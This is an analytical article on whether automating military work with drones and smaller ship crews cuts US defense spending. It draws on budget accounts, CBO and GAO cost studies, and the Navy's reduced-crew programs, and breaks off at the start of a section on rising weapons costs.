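# Will military automation cut defense spending or feed a costlier arms race?

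## What would have to be true for automation to cut defense spending?

Military automation uses technology to do work that soldiers, sailors and aircrew used to do. An old example is the mechanical loader that cuts a tank's crew from four to three, and a newer one is a drone that finds and attacks targets without a person directing each step. Armed forces buy such machines because commanders can send them where they would hesitate to send people, because machines do not tire, and because a force with fewer people to pay, feed, house, treat and support in retirement ought to cost less. Whether it does in practice depends on what the machines cost, what happens to the people they replace and what governments do with any savings.

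The United States spends more on defense than any other country and publishes its accounts in unusual detail, so its figures give the clearest test. For fiscal year 2026, which ran from October 1, 2025 to September 30, 2026, Congress provided just over $1 trillion to the Department of Defense. The department has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, so both names appear in its recent documents.

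People often confuse remote control, autonomy and automation. Under remote control, a person steers the machine from somewhere else. An autonomous machine picks its own actions within limits that people set. Automation is the wider term and covers both, along with older devices such as autopilots. An uncrewed system (a vehicle, ship or aircraft with nobody aboard) can be remotely controlled, autonomous or some of each. The difference matters for the budget because remote control moves the pilot from the cockpit to a screen, and the pilot must still be paid. Autonomy could reduce the number of operators if one person can supervise ten machines. American budget documents do not separate the two. The Department of War's *Budget Overview* (2026) puts them under a single heading, "autonomous and remotely operated systems", and the dollar total doesn't show how many operators the machines will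 need.

### The claim

The strongest version of the claim is that a country could automate much of its military's work, keep the same military power, and spend less on defense. There is a serious case for it. A soldier costs money every year, and that cost tends to grow. The Congressional Budget Office calculated in *Military Compensation* (2023) that the department's inflation-adjusted compensation cost per service member was 184 percent higher in the 2024 budget request than in 1973, the year the draft ended. Federal law also ties the yearly military raise to civilian wages, which would mean 3.6 percent for 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). Machines, by contrast, usually get cheaper to build as factories make more of them, and copying a program costs almost nothing. An uncrewed vehicle can also be smaller because it needs no seats, oxygen or crew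 armor.

When Elon Musk was looking for a couple of trillion dollars in federal cuts, a writer in the magazine The American Conservative told him that defense would have to contribute, and that the way to do it was to "take a katana to the Navy and the Air Force" and replace ships and aircraft with drones. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, wrote that enthusiasm for military AI and automation rests partly on confidence that they will "make future capabilities cheaper than traditional military hardware". It called that a fair assumption "on the surface", since service members are "the most expensive single item on the annual budget".

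The magazine's argument for savings is about cheaper hardware, and the think tank's is about people. Those are different parts of the budget, and the amounts available to save differ a good deal.

Two weaker claims often accompany the claim that automation will cut defense spending. Both can be true while spending rises every year, so evidence for them is not evidence that automation will cut it. The first is that automation saves lives. A robot that clears mines in place of a soldier may be worth having even if it costs more than the soldier did. The second is that automation buys more force for the same money. An essay for the Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford University, took this line, urging the Pentagon to "fire the contractors and use that money to procure AI-driven unmanned systems". The essay complained that America spends too little on defense, so it was not arguing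 for a smaller budget. Richard Danzig, Navy secretary under President Clinton, stood somewhere in between. According to Fortune (2025), he thought Musk's cost-cutting team could do more good by making the Pentagon efficient than by cutting its costs.

### Where the money goes

Congress divides the defense budget into accounts. The figures below come from the Department of War's *Overview* (2026) and are in current dollars. They include $151.5 billion from the 2025 reconciliation act, which Congress passed separately from the yearly spending bills under a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate.

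| Account | What it mainly pays for | Fiscal 2026, $ billions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel | Pay, allowances, moving costs, money set aside for pensions and retiree health care | 196.9 | 19.5% |
| Operation and maintenance | Fuel, repairs, training, civilian staff, health care | 354.8 | 35.2% |
| Procurement | Weapons and equipment | 219.2 | 21.7% |
| Research, development, test and evaluation | Designing and testing new systems | 209.4 | 20.8% |
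| Construction, family housing, revolving funds | Buildings and internal accounts | 28.8 | 2.9% |
| Total | | 1,009.1 | 100% |

Military personnel is only the fourth-largest account. Without the reconciliation money, which went mostly to weapons and research, it ranks second at 22.5 percent, well behind operation and maintenance at 39 percent. The Atlantic Council's description of personnel as the "most expensive single item" therefore does not match the accounts as Congress writes them, though adding the personnel costs in other accounts brings it closer.

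Analysts sometimes quote a much higher share for the cost of running the force. *DoD's 2026 Budget Request* (Congressional Budget Office, 2026) combines military personnel with operation and maintenance as "operation and support", which made up $558 billion, or 58 percent, of the department's request for 2026. That figure covers more than the cost of people, because a large part of it buys fuel, spare parts and overhauls, which uncrewed aircraft also need.

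Defense budgets also spread the effects of automation across several accounts. When a machine replaces a soldier, most of the saving appears under military personnel. The machine's design is charged to research, its purchase and many later upgrades to procurement, and its fuel and repairs to operation and maintenance. A manager who looks only at the personnel account will see a saving whether or not total spending falls.

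### What one service member costs

Official figures for the cost of a service member differ in what they count. The smallest is regular military compensation, which covers what members receive in basic pay, housing and food allowances, and related tax savings. For fiscal 2027, the White House (2026) puts the average above $155,400 for officers and above $90,000 for enlisted members.

A soldier costs the government more than the soldier's pay. The Department of War sets rates for its personnel, which it uses when it lends them to other agencies or charges foreign governments for their work. American law requires it to charge foreign buyers "the full cost to the United States Government", so the rates for foreign buyers are the nearest thing to an official full price. The department's *Military Composite Standard Pay and Reimbursement Rates Fiscal Year 2027*, which took effect on October 1,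 2026, lists those rates as $106,085 a year for an Army E-4 (a specialist or corporal, typically a few years into service) and $208,884 for a captain. The E-4's rate includes $42,110 in average basic pay. Most of the rest is allowances, pension contributions, the cost of moving between bases, and health care for the member's family and for the member after retirement.

Even this price leaves things out. In the Department of Defense's *Military Composite Standard Pay and Reimbursement Rates Fiscal Year 2026*, officials warned that the standard rate on which these prices build is not the "fully-burdened cost of military personnel for workforce-mix decisions". Choosing between a person and a machine is a decision of just that kind. The missing costs sit in several places:

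- **Health care** for serving members and their families comes out of operation and maintenance. The 2026 price list puts it at $13,584 per member. The price for foreign buyers includes this sum, but the personnel account does not.
- **Housing** is split. Members who rent off base, or from the private companies that now run most family housing on base, pay with an allowance from the personnel account. Barracks and government-run family homes draw on maintenance, construction and family housing money.
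- **Family services** such as commissaries, schools and child care come out of other accounts again.
- **Veterans' benefits** are not in the defense budget at all. The Department of Veterans Affairs pays them, and Congress gave it $445.5 billion for fiscal 2026, according to the legislative news site Legis1.

Veterans' benefits are the biggest omission and the hardest to assign to one soldier. Most of this year's $445.5 billion goes to people who left the force long ago, and replacing a serving soldier changes none of that spending. The relevant figure is the future benefit cost that one more year of service creates, which Woodward (2026) estimated at about $90,000 per active-duty member in *Accrual Accounting for Veterans' Benefits*, a Congressional Budget Office working paper. The government would set aside that amount each year if it recorded the benefits when members earn them, as the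 Pentagon already does for pensions.

The Reserve Forces Policy Board, an advisory body on the reserves, criticized the Pentagon's cost model in *Requiring the Use of Fully Burdened and Life Cycle Personnel Costs* for leaving out procurement, construction and research, which it considered very large elements of the full cost. Including them may be right for comparing active with reserve units, but it would inflate the estimated saving from replacing people with machines, because machines also need weapons, buildings and research.

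### The most a smaller force could save

Suppose machines that cost nothing took over the work of one in ten active-duty service members. Congress authorized 1,302,800 active-duty troops for fiscal 2026, so the force would shrink by 130,280 people, about three-quarters the size of the Marine Corps.

*Military Personnel Programs (M-1)* (2026), the department's detailed personnel accounts, shows about $167 billion for the active force in 2026, including retiree health contributions. That is about $128,000 per authorized member, which is higher than the cost of an E-4 because the average includes sergeants, pilots and generals. The figures below add health care and then future veterans' benefits.

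| Cost | Per member | For 130,280 members | Share of 2026 defense budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel account | $128,000 | $16.7 billion | 1.7% |
| Health care | $13,600 | $1.8 billion | 0.2% |
| **Within the defense budget** | **$142,000** | **$18.5 billion** | **1.8%** |
| Future veterans' benefits | $90,000 | $11.7 billion | outside it |
| All federal costs | $232,000 | $30.2 billion | |

So the defense budget would save at most about $18.5 billion a year. The savings on veterans' benefits would come gradually, over the decades when the replaced soldiers would have claimed them. The full $30.2 billion in savings is about 2.1 percent of the defense and veterans' budgets combined.

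The saving depends on who leaves. If all 130,280 were Army E-4s, the defense saving would be $13.5 billion at 2026 prices. If all were captains, it would be $26.2 billion. Housing and family services might add another billion or so. If operation and maintenance also shrank by a tenth, the total would reach $52 billion, or 5.2 percent of the budget. But that assumes a tenth fewer flying hours, ship repairs and civilian employees, and machines that use no fuel or spare parts, so it would not be replacing soldiers with machines at constant strength.

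The defense budget grew by $147 billion between fiscal 2025 and 2026, eight times the ceiling. Even dismissing the entire active force would cut the 2026 budget by only about $185 billion, a little over 18 percent.

The potential savings are larger for hardware than for personnel. Procurement and research together took $428.6 billion in 2026, so a tenth of that is $42.9 billion, more than twice the most that could be saved on personnel. The budget also supports The American Conservative's choice of target. Procurement and research came to $135 billion for the Navy Department, which includes the Marine Corps, and $150 billion for the Air Force Department, though the Air Force figure includes a large sum for activities outside the service. The Army got $48 billion. If cheap drones could do the work of destroyers and fighters, they would save more than any payroll cut could. That is far from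 certain, because the drones would have to match what those ships and aircraft do at a lower price, and keep that price from one generation to the next.

### Three tests

The ceiling assumes free machines, complete layoffs and a government that leaves the proceeds unspent. Dropping those assumptions one at a time gives three tests, and a program has to pass all of them before spending falls. They fit in one line:

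change in yearly spending = M + X − (r × N × c)

Automation cuts defense spending only if r × N × c is greater than M + X. N is the number of people whose work the machines do, c is the yearly cost of employing one person, and r is the share of those people who actually leave the payroll. M is the yearly cost of the machines, spread over their whole lives, and X is what the government spends each year on additional weapons because of the savings.

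**The machine must cost less over its life than the people it replaces.** On the figures above, a machine that does one person's work can cost up to about $142,000 a year, or $2.8 million in constant dollars over 20 years. That total has to cover a share of development, the purchase, fuel, repairs, software updates, disposal and the pay of any new staff who run it. The case for savings is strongest for jobs like a guard post that needs someone awake every hour of the week, which takes at least four people working 40-hour weeks. A machine that really could stand guard alone could cost nearly $600,000 a year before it cost more than those people. If the machine also replaces a crewed ship or aircraft, the cost of that ship or aircraft should be added to the cost of the people replaced.

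An estimate for replacing service members with civilians shows how much of the gross saving tends to remain after paying for the replacement. In the 2010s the Congressional Budget Office's *Military Personnel* page listed an option to give 80,000 military support jobs to civilian employees, which could eventually save $3.1 billion to $5.7 billion a year. That is $39,000 to $71,000 per job in the prices of the time, well short of what a service member costs, because most of the money would have gone to paying the civilians. Machines may save more or less than civilians would, and the most obvious evidence is the record of uncrewed aircraft, which still need crews on the ground.

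**The people whom machines replace must leave the payroll.** Congress sets end strength, the number of service members each US branch may have, so a commander whose unit gets a new machine cannot shrink the force alone. The unit can move the displaced soldiers to other work, including operating and repairing the machine. Recruiting shortages also reduce the saving, because a machine that fills a post the Army could not fill anyway takes nobody off the payroll. The Pentagon's 2027 request would add 40,100 active members to the authorized total.

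A smaller force does not guarantee lower personnel costs, either. Between 1999 and the 2024 budget request, Pentagon and Veterans Affairs spending on military compensation rose 134 percent after inflation, while the numbers of service members and veterans both fell. Richer benefits and more disability claims outweighed the lower headcount. Automation might still have kept costs lower than they would otherwise have been, but comparing one year's budget with the next would not have shown the saving.

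The two tests also interact. Suppose the machines cost $75,000 a year for each person they replace, roughly half what the person costs, and half of the 130,280 people stay on in other jobs. The machines then cost $9.8 billion a year and the departures save $9.2 billion, so spending rises by about half a billion dollars even though the machines are cheaper than the people they replace. At that price, 53 percent of the people would have to leave for spending to break even.

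**The government must not spend the savings on more weapons.** Otherwise, automation buys more force for the same money but doesn't cut spending. If the Hoover essay's plan worked perfectly, the contractors would be gone and the Pentagon would own many more uncrewed systems, but the budget would be the same size. Cutting old weapons to pay for new ones also leaves total spending unchanged. According to Developments Today's *Pentagon signals drones may outrank legacy systems in budget squeeze*, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said the department was prepared to give up some "exquisite weapons and systems" to protect its drone money if Congress did not pass a new reconciliation bill.

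Whether automation cuts defense spending also depends on rival governments. If an opponent uses the same technology to build more weapons, a government that had planned to keep the savings may decide that doing so is too risky.

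## Have machines with small crews, or none, cost less to run?

In the U.S. military, large uncrewed aircraft have usually cost less per flight hour than crewed ones, but ships with smaller crews have mostly cost more to run. The Air Force has flown large uncrewed aircraft since the 1990s. The Navy began cutting the crews of its warships in 2001 and then built a class of ship around a crew of 40. Neither effort reduced total costs, though for different reasons.

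### A drone and a patrol plane

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) published the most careful comparison of aircraft, *Usage Patterns and Costs of Unmanned Aerial Systems*, in June 2021. It covers three uncrewed and six crewed aircraft that do similar surveillance work, and works out full costs for one pair, the RQ-4 Global Hawk and the P-8 Poseidon. Crews fly the Global Hawk, a large Air Force jet, from the ground, and it can stay up for more than a day. The Poseidon is a crewed Navy patrol aircraft based on the Boeing 737 airliner.

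CBO first compared recurring yearly costs, such as crews, fuel and repairs, then added the cost of acquiring the aircraft to get a life-cycle cost per flying hour. *CBO compares cost of UAS and manned ISR aircraft*, a post on the defense-buying blog Acquisition Talk, reports most of the figures below. The third and fourth rows follow from the others by subtraction and division.

| | RQ-4 (uncrewed) | P-8 (crewed) |
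|---|---|---|
| Recurring cost per flying hour | $18,700 | $29,900 |
| Average acquisition cost per aircraft | $239 million | $307 million |
| Acquisition cost per flying hour | $16,500 | $12,400 |
| Flying hours over the average aircraft's life | about 14,500 | about 24,800 |
| **Life-cycle cost per flying hour** | **$35,200** | **$42,300** |
| Flying hours per aircraft per year | 945 | 589 |
| Aircraft lost per million flying hours | 23 | 0 |

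The RQ-4's recurring cost per hour is 38 percent lower than the P-8's, a saving of $11,200. Its life-cycle cost per hour, which includes the purchase, is 17 percent lower, a saving of $7,100. The saving shrinks even though the RQ-4 costs $68 million less to acquire, because the Navy can spread the price of a P-8 over many more hours. If an RQ-4 lasted as many hours as a P-8, its purchase would come to about $9,600 an hour and the life-cycle saving would be 33 percent.

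RQ-4s have shorter lives partly because CBO expected the Air Force to retire them sooner and partly because they crash. From 1994 to 2019, the fleet lost 23 aircraft per million flight hours, or one for about every 43,500 hours, while the Navy had not lost a P-8. The RQ-4's rate includes its early years, and the accident rate of uncrewed aircraft has fallen over time. War can raise losses, as it did for the Air Force's MQ-9 drones in the war with Iran.

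Yearly hours matter most for a budget. Multiplying them by the recurring cost per hour gives a yearly running cost of about $17.7 million for an RQ-4 and $17.6 million for a P-8. The RQ-4's cost per hour is 38 percent lower only because it flies 60 percent more hours for about the same yearly money. A government would spend less on running costs only if it needed a fixed number of hours and bought fewer aircraft to fly them. To cover 10,000 hours a year, it would need about 11 RQ-4s or 17 P-8s. If it bought the same number of aircraft and flew them more, it would get more surveillance for the same running costs.

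Even the 17 percent figure is uncertain. The P-8's 589 hours are a Navy projection, and the fleet has flown more than that in recent years, which would lower its cost per hour. On the other hand, the blog Acquisition Talk pointed out that the P-8 was still new when CBO did its analysis, and aircraft tend to cost more to maintain as they age. The two aircraft also do different jobs, and the P-8 carries far more than the RQ-4's 3,000 pounds of equipment. The blog suggested that it would have been fairer to compare the E-11A, a crewed jet, with the EQ-4B, a version of the Global Hawk, because both relay communications over a battlefield. *A Note on Estimating the Relative Costs of Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Keating, Kerman and Arthur, 2022), published in an economics journal, describes CBO's method and reports the same 38 and 17 percent. It uses the same pair of aircraft, so it is not an independent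 test of CBO's result.

Comparisons of smaller drones show much larger savings. The Atlantic Council cited Pentagon reimbursement rates of $737 an hour for the MQ-9 Reaper, a propeller-driven armed drone, and $22,397 for the U-2, a crewed spy plane. *Reimagining the MQ-9 Reaper* (2021), from the Mitchell Institute, a think tank that argues for air power, put the Reaper at 11 percent of the Air Force's flying hours but only 2.6 percent of the cost of its flying-hour program. These figures exclude the purchase price, and a flying-hour program mostly covers fuel and parts, not the crews' pay.

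Hourly costs reflect an aircraft's size more than whether it carries a crew. CBO put the recurring costs of the MQ-9 Reaper and its predecessor, the MQ-1 Predator, at roughly $5,000 or less per hour. The RC-26, a small propeller plane with people aboard, was in the same range, while the E-8, a crewed jet with a large radar for tracking vehicles, cost about $100,000. Replacing an E-8 with a Reaper saves a great deal of money but gives up the large radar.

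### The people on the ground

The Air Force organizes its drone flights into "combat lines", each of which keeps one aircraft over a target at every hour of the day. In *Rethinking the Role of Remotely Crewed Systems in the Future Force*, a 2021 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Todd Harrison found that a line takes four MQ-1s or MQ-9s and 108 people.

| | Control element, at a home base | Launch and recovery element, near the fighting | Total |
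|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| Sensor operators | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| Everyone else | 29 | 53 | 82 |
| Total | 49 | 59 | 108 |

The average service member costs the defense budget $142,000 a year, so the 108 people who keep one aircraft over one place cost about $15 million a year.

The control element uses ten pilots to fill one seat, while a round-the-clock guard post takes about four people. Harrison attributed the higher number to limits on flying time, rest rules and the Air Force's wish to have a pilot and a sensor operator in control of each aircraft at all times. The second group of pilots is needed because a radio signal, travelling at the speed of light, takes about 540 milliseconds to go from a ground station up to a high-orbit satellite, down to the aircraft and back. That delay is too long for landing a plane by hand, so a local crew with a direct radio link handles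 takeoffs and landings. So while an aircraft is on station, at least two pilots and two sensor operators are on duty for it, one of each at home and one of each abroad.

The RQ-4 needs even more pilots, with a reported 15 for each seat at the control element.

Analysts disagree about how many people drones need compared with crewed aircraft. The Center for a New American Security (2017) wrote that larger drones often need more people than a typical crewed aircraft. The Center for Strategic and International Studies used Congressional Budget Office (CBO) counts of military staff for units of 12 aircraft. In those counts, the MQ-9 drone was near the bottom of the range for crewed fighters, bombers and transports, and the RQ-4 drone was in the middle. In Air Force cost data for 2010 to 2017, personnel for one MQ-9 cost about as much as personnel for one F-22 fighter, and personnel for one MQ-1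 drone cost about as much as personnel for one F-16. Neither dataset counts the analysts who watch the drones' video, and CBO's also leaves out civilians and contractors. Those omissions could account for much of the disagreement.

A drone patrol needs many analysts. The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area* (2015), a graphic of the jobs behind one 24-hour patrol, lists a video crew of 30 and another 12 people on signals intelligence, meaning intercepted communications. Harrison deliberately left analysts out because the same cameras on a crewed plane, flying the same hours, would produce the same video and need the same people to watch it. That is fair for choosing between two aircraft but less so for explaining how drones affected the budget, because the services flew many more hours once they had drones and needed people to watch all that video.

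Drones also gave the Air Force a new staffing problem. By September 2019, 20 percent of its drone pilot posts and 28 percent of its sensor operator posts were empty. *Unmanned Aerial Systems*, by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, described crews under constant combat duty with too little time to train or recover. In 2017 the Air Force adopted a policy of giving units regular time away from combat, which required still more people. In May 2024 officials told GAO that the shortage had ended because enough crew members were staying in the service.

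### Where the extra hours went

If drones had replaced crewed aircraft, the crewed fleets should have flown less, but Harrison found no such drop in the records. The crewed U-2 and the uncrewed RQ-4 are both high-altitude surveillance aircraft with many of the same capabilities. The fleet of just over 30 U-2s kept flying 16,000 to 17,000 hours a year between fiscal 2010 and 2017, while the 37 RQ-4s were flying more than 32,000 hours a year by 2015. At CBO's figure of $18,700 an hour, the RQ-4 flights cost roughly $600 million a year, on top of what the Air Force was paying for the U-2s.

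Flying hours grew more for lower-flying drones. The MQ-1 and MQ-9 fleets together reached 385,000 hours in fiscal 2017, about six times as many as all the Air Force's crewed surveillance aircraft combined. That is an average of 44 drones in the air at any moment. The MQ-9 peaked at almost 1,500 hours a year per aircraft, against 400 to 800 for most crewed surveillance planes. But the crewed MC-12, a converted business turboprop that the Air Force rushed into service for Iraq and Afghanistan, passed 1,500 hours for a few years, so heavy use depends on what commanders ask for as well as on having nobody aboard.

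Harrison's explanation is that commanders had wanted far more surveillance than the crewed fleet could supply. They immediately used all the capacity that drones added, and round-the-clock video made them ask for more. General Herbert Carlisle of the Air Force's Air Combat Command spoke in 2016 of an "insatiable demand". Economists call this a rebound effect: when something becomes cheaper to use, people use so much more of it that the savings shrink or disappear. In terms of the budget test, almost nobody left the payroll, because the drones did work that nobody had been doing.

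General Atomics, which makes the MQ-1 and MQ-9, helped pay for the CSIS study. The company gains little from the finding that its aircraft did not cut costs, so that finding is easier to trust than the study's advice to use remotely crewed systems much more widely.

Drones may have saved money by reducing the use of other aircraft. The Mitchell Institute argued that without Reapers, the Air Force would wear out its most advanced and expensive aircraft watching lightly defended places. It said two decades of such flying over the Middle East had already aged those aircraft faster than planned. If commanders would otherwise have sent fighters, every Reaper hour saved several times its cost. But by the institute's own account, fighters were flying those missions during the same years that drone hours were rising sharply. The drones may have spared the fighters some wear, but it is impossible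 to tell how much from flying hours alone.

### Smaller crews on old ships

About 70 percent of a warship's life-cycle cost goes to operating and supporting it, including paying its crew, according to GAO's *Right-Sizing Navy Ship Crews* (2017). In October 2001 the Navy started an effort called optimal manning to run ships with fewer sailors. It tested the idea on one cruiser and one destroyer and extended it to both classes in March 2004.

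Some of the cut in crew size came from changing the work. GAO's *Military Readiness* (2010) describes how the Navy stopped posting lookouts on the left and right sides of the ship in normal conditions at sea and merged several watch stations into one. Some came from changes to the Navy's staffing model. In February 2002 the Navy raised the model's standard workweek from 67 to 70 hours, which alone reduces the number of sailors required for the same workload by about 4 percent. It also trimmed the model's allowances for lost time. By 2009 the model's requirement for enlisted sailors on cruisers and destroyers had fallen by about 20 percent, and actual crews had shrunk by about 16 percent.

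The Navy had done this without checking the numbers in the ways its own rules required. It counted only work at sea, on the old assumption that crews have less to do in port, but sailors told GAO that work in port was growing. During the same years, it replaced a six-month course for new officers with computer lessons they took aboard, which saved about $50 million a year. Ship commanders said sailors trained on computers needed more teaching on the job, and there were now fewer people on board to teach them.

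GAO's *Navy Force Structure* (2017) compared costs from the start of optimal manning through fiscal 2015. The figures for each ship class come from *Navy Readiness* (Pendleton, 2017), Senate testimony by the GAO director in charge of the work. They show the average yearly change per ship in millions of 2015 dollars, and the last column is the sum of the first two.

| Ship class | Personnel cost | Maintenance cost | Net change |
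|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers | −0.7 | +12.7 | +12.0 |
| Destroyers | −0.6 | +9.3 | +8.7 |
| Amphibious assault ships | −10.8 | +14.7 | +3.9 |
| Dock landing ships | +0.8 | +8.8 | +9.6 |
| Aircraft carriers | −14.6 | +41.0 | +26.4 |

In every class, maintenance costs rose by more than personnel costs fell, and on dock landing ships personnel costs did not fall at all. GAO did not separate the effect of smaller crews from that of longer deployments and other pressures, and Navy officials blamed all of them. Maintenance costs also kept rising for most classes after the Navy ended the policy in 2012, which suggests other causes, or damage that built up while crews were short.

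Going by the table, smaller crews would have wiped out the personnel saving if they caused at least roughly 6 percent of the rise in maintenance costs on destroyers, 36 percent on carriers and 73 percent on amphibious assault ships. The case that the policy lost money is therefore strong for cruisers and destroyers and weaker for assault ships. The Navy had begun restoring crews in 2010, which makes the policy look worse in this comparison because the personnel saving was smaller by 2015 than at its peak.

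The remaining sailors each did more work. A 2014 Navy study found them doing 90 hours of productive work a week, against a standard of 70, and spending 108 hours on duty, against a standard of 81. In GAO's 2017 interview *The Size and Composition of Navy Ship Crews*, John Pendleton called this an illustration of "the no-such-thing-as-a-free-lunch adage". The Navy later recalculated crew sizes using more realistic hours and found that a destroyer needed 32 more people than it had previously estimated, an increase of about 10 percent. At 2026 personnel costs, the additional crew would cost about $4.5 million a year per ship.

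Optimal manning is only limited evidence about automation. The Navy hoped to make better use of technology on board, but it cut crews without installing machines that could do the missing sailors' maintenance, so the work of removing rust and making repairs remained.

### A ship designed for 40

The Littoral Combat Ship is a better test because the Navy designed it from the start for a small crew. It is a fast, light ship for shallow coastal water, and the Navy originally planned to run it with 32 sailors and eight officers. Contractors did much of the maintenance. The Navy bought 35 of the ships.

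The crews grew from 40 to 50 and then, in 2016, to 70, when the Navy gave each ship one permanent mission (Defense News, 2021). The Navy also planned to rotate crews through the ships, so the payroll for each ship covered more people than were on board. GAO's *Littoral Combat Ship* (2022) shows a 2019 plan for 66 crews of 50 people for the 35 ships, or about 94 people per ship.

Using budget data, Defense News calculated that one of these ships cost about $70 million a year to operate. The Navy disputed that and said the cost was closer to $50 million, though its own 2019 cost report to Congress had estimated $59.4 million. An Arleigh Burke destroyer cost around $81 million, but it is much more heavily armed and, at about 9,400 tons, weighs nearly three times as much.

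A destroyer has a crew of 300 to 400, at least 200 more people than the Navy was paying for on each Littoral Combat Ship. At $142,000 per person, the larger crew costs at least $28 million more a year. By the Navy's figure, the smaller ship saves $31 million overall, so its other costs are nearly as high as the destroyer's. By the Defense News figure, it saves only $11 million, so its other costs are a good deal higher.

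Most of the money went to maintenance, which cost about $1.5 billion in 2019 dollars from 2009 to 2019. GAO gives total running costs as $2.5 billion in one place and $2.87 billion in another, so maintenance was between half and 62 percent of the total. Personnel cost $567 million.

GAO's *Littoral Combat Ship* (2021) traces much of the trouble to the small crew. These ships rely on contractors for maintenance more than any other Navy ship. American law generally bars foreign firms from some of the work, so the Navy pays to fly American contractors out to ships abroad for routine jobs. Estimated travel costs for the 18 work orders GAO examined ranged from a few thousand dollars to more than $1 million each. Many of the ship's systems are commercial products that no other Navy ship uses, and the Navy never obtained the technical data to repair them itself, so it has to wait for the manufacturers.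 Sailors also have to escort the contractors for security and safety, which uses up some of the time the contractors are there to save.

Some of the cost has nothing to do with crew size. The Navy was supporting two different designs of the ship, and on one of them a gear that combines the power of four engines kept failing. Navy officials also argued that the first four ships differed from the later ones and were a poor guide to future costs.

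Even so, the Navy gave up on the idea. In 2021 its top officer, Admiral Michael Gilday, said it was trying to shift maintenance from contractors to sailors. It first planned to send teams of Navy mechanics to the ships. According to later updates to GAO's *Littoral Combat Ship* (2022), the Navy dropped those teams by May 2024, after Congress required one crew per ship in place of rotating crews. The Navy said the single crew would be large enough to maintain the ship, as on other classes, but it had not updated its cost estimates to reflect the larger crew.

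### Where machines did take work away

The Navy's five-inch gun is the clearest success. It needed 15 to 27 sailors in the Second World War, and on a modern destroyer, according to the Atlantic Council, it needs six. At today's personnel costs, the difference is worth $1.3 million to $3 million a year. But the payroll did not shrink, because the Navy gave the sailors other jobs, such as hunting submarines, shooting down ballistic missiles and launching cruise missiles. Destroyers had crews of 329 in that war and have 300 to 400 today. This may well have been a better use of the sailors, since the ships are now far more powerful.

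Drone pilots can also cost less to train. Once the Air Force stopped retraining experienced pilots for drones and created a separate career for drone pilots, it could train each one for about 95 percent less than a conventional pilot, by some estimates that CSIS cites. The Air Force insisted on officers, but the Army allowed enlisted soldiers to fly its version of the Predator, which takes off and lands by itself and lets the operator steer by pointing and clicking on a screen. Based on the Pentagon's full price for each rank, a specialist costs about $103,000 a year less than a captain, so filling a line's ten pilot seats with specialists instead of captains would save about $1 million a year with no added automation.

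Harrison thought the Air Force could cut crews further. Automatic takeoff and landing would remove the six pilots and sensor operators from the launch and recovery team. Simpler controls could let one person do both jobs at home, which would remove ten more. One operator could also watch several aircraft. In 2021 the Mitchell Institute said the technology for controlling several Reapers from one ground station was mature, but the Air Force's staffing rules still required a pilot and a sensor operator for each aircraft.

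If all three changes worked, with each operator handling three aircraft, a combat line would need about 85 people instead of 108, a saving of 21 percent, or roughly $3.3 million a year. Even a fully autonomous drone would remove only the 26 pilots and sensor operators. More than half of the people in a line are mechanics, who would still be needed if the drone flew itself. Harrison suggested using software to predict which parts will fail, and perhaps robots for routine servicing. He thought this was a more promising use of AI in the near term than smarter flying.

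Automation worked for tasks that end when the machine has done them, such as loading a shell or landing a plane. Painting a hull and repairing a pump still have to be done when a ship has fewer sailors. On the older warships the Navy put that work off or gave it to exhausted crews, and on the Littoral Combat Ship it paid contractors to fly out and do it. The designers had automated much of the ship's operation but had not found a cheaper way to maintain it.

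Surveillance drones failed to save money for another reason: they did the work well, but commanders kept wanting more of it. Harrison expected larger savings from missions that are rare in peacetime, such as air combat or firing missiles from uncrewed ships. Operators could train almost entirely on simulators, and the services could keep the machines in storage or with part-time reserve units, using them mainly for tests. An uncrewed fighter stored for most of the year uses little fuel and needs few mechanics, whereas a crewed fighter must fly all year to keep its pilot in practice. This is the best case for savings, but it depends on commanders leaving the machines in storage. Harrison warned that many would still have peacetime duties, such as reassuring allies and collecting intelligence.

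Savings will be harder to achieve with uncrewed ships than with uncrewed aircraft. A drone returns to its mechanics every day or so, but an uncrewed ship can be at sea for months with nobody aboard to fix a leak or replace a filter. Either its machinery has to run that long without maintenance or someone has to travel to the ship to do the work, which is how the Littoral Combat Ship's costs grew. In 2020 the Navy's plans called for 140 to 240 remotely crewed or optionally crewed vessels within 30 years. More recently, GAO's *Navy Ships* found that the service was short of spare parts and qualified maintenance staff for the 149 combat surface ships it already had in November 2024, and that it kept putting off repairs.

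## Why does each generation of weapons cost more, and will drones follow?

A military that replaces people with machines also has to replace those machines when they wear out or fall behind their rivals. For aircraft, ships and tanks, this happens every few decades, and the successor usually costs more, even after inflation. Compensation per American service member has also risen, by about 2 percent a year after inflation since 1973, based on Congressional Budget Office figures. If machine prices rise faster than that, a machine that is cheaper than a soldier today could lose that advantage after one or two replacements.

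People often mix up two problems when they complain about the price of weapons. *Defence investment cost escalation* (Hove and Lillekvelland, 2015), a report for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, distinguishes them. Cost escalation is the rise in real unit cost from one generation of a weapon to the next, while cost growth is the rise in one program's cost above its own earlier estimate. If an air force paid $50 million for each of its old fighters, planned to pay $80 million for each new one and ended up paying $100 million, all in constant dollars, the cost growth would be $20 million per fighter and the escalation $50 million. Even if the program had met its estimate, each new fighter would have cost 60 percent more than an old one.

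Better management can reduce cost growth but does much less about escalation. A program's total cost can also stay flat while the price of each weapon rises. If the price per aircraft doubles and the government buys half as many, the program shows no cost growth. Hove and Lillekvelland cite a RAND study of 35 mature American programs whose total costs had grown by 11 percent. Schedule changes added 10 percentage points, new requirements 7 and estimating errors 6, while buying fewer weapons subtracted 12.

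### One aircraft for the whole budget

Norman Augustine, a former under secretary of the Army who later ran Lockheed Martin, made the best-known projection of rising weapons costs. He plotted the prices of American tactical aircraft from 1910 onward and found that they quadrupled every ten years. Extending that trend, he wrote, "In the year 2054, the entire defense budget will purchase just one aircraft."

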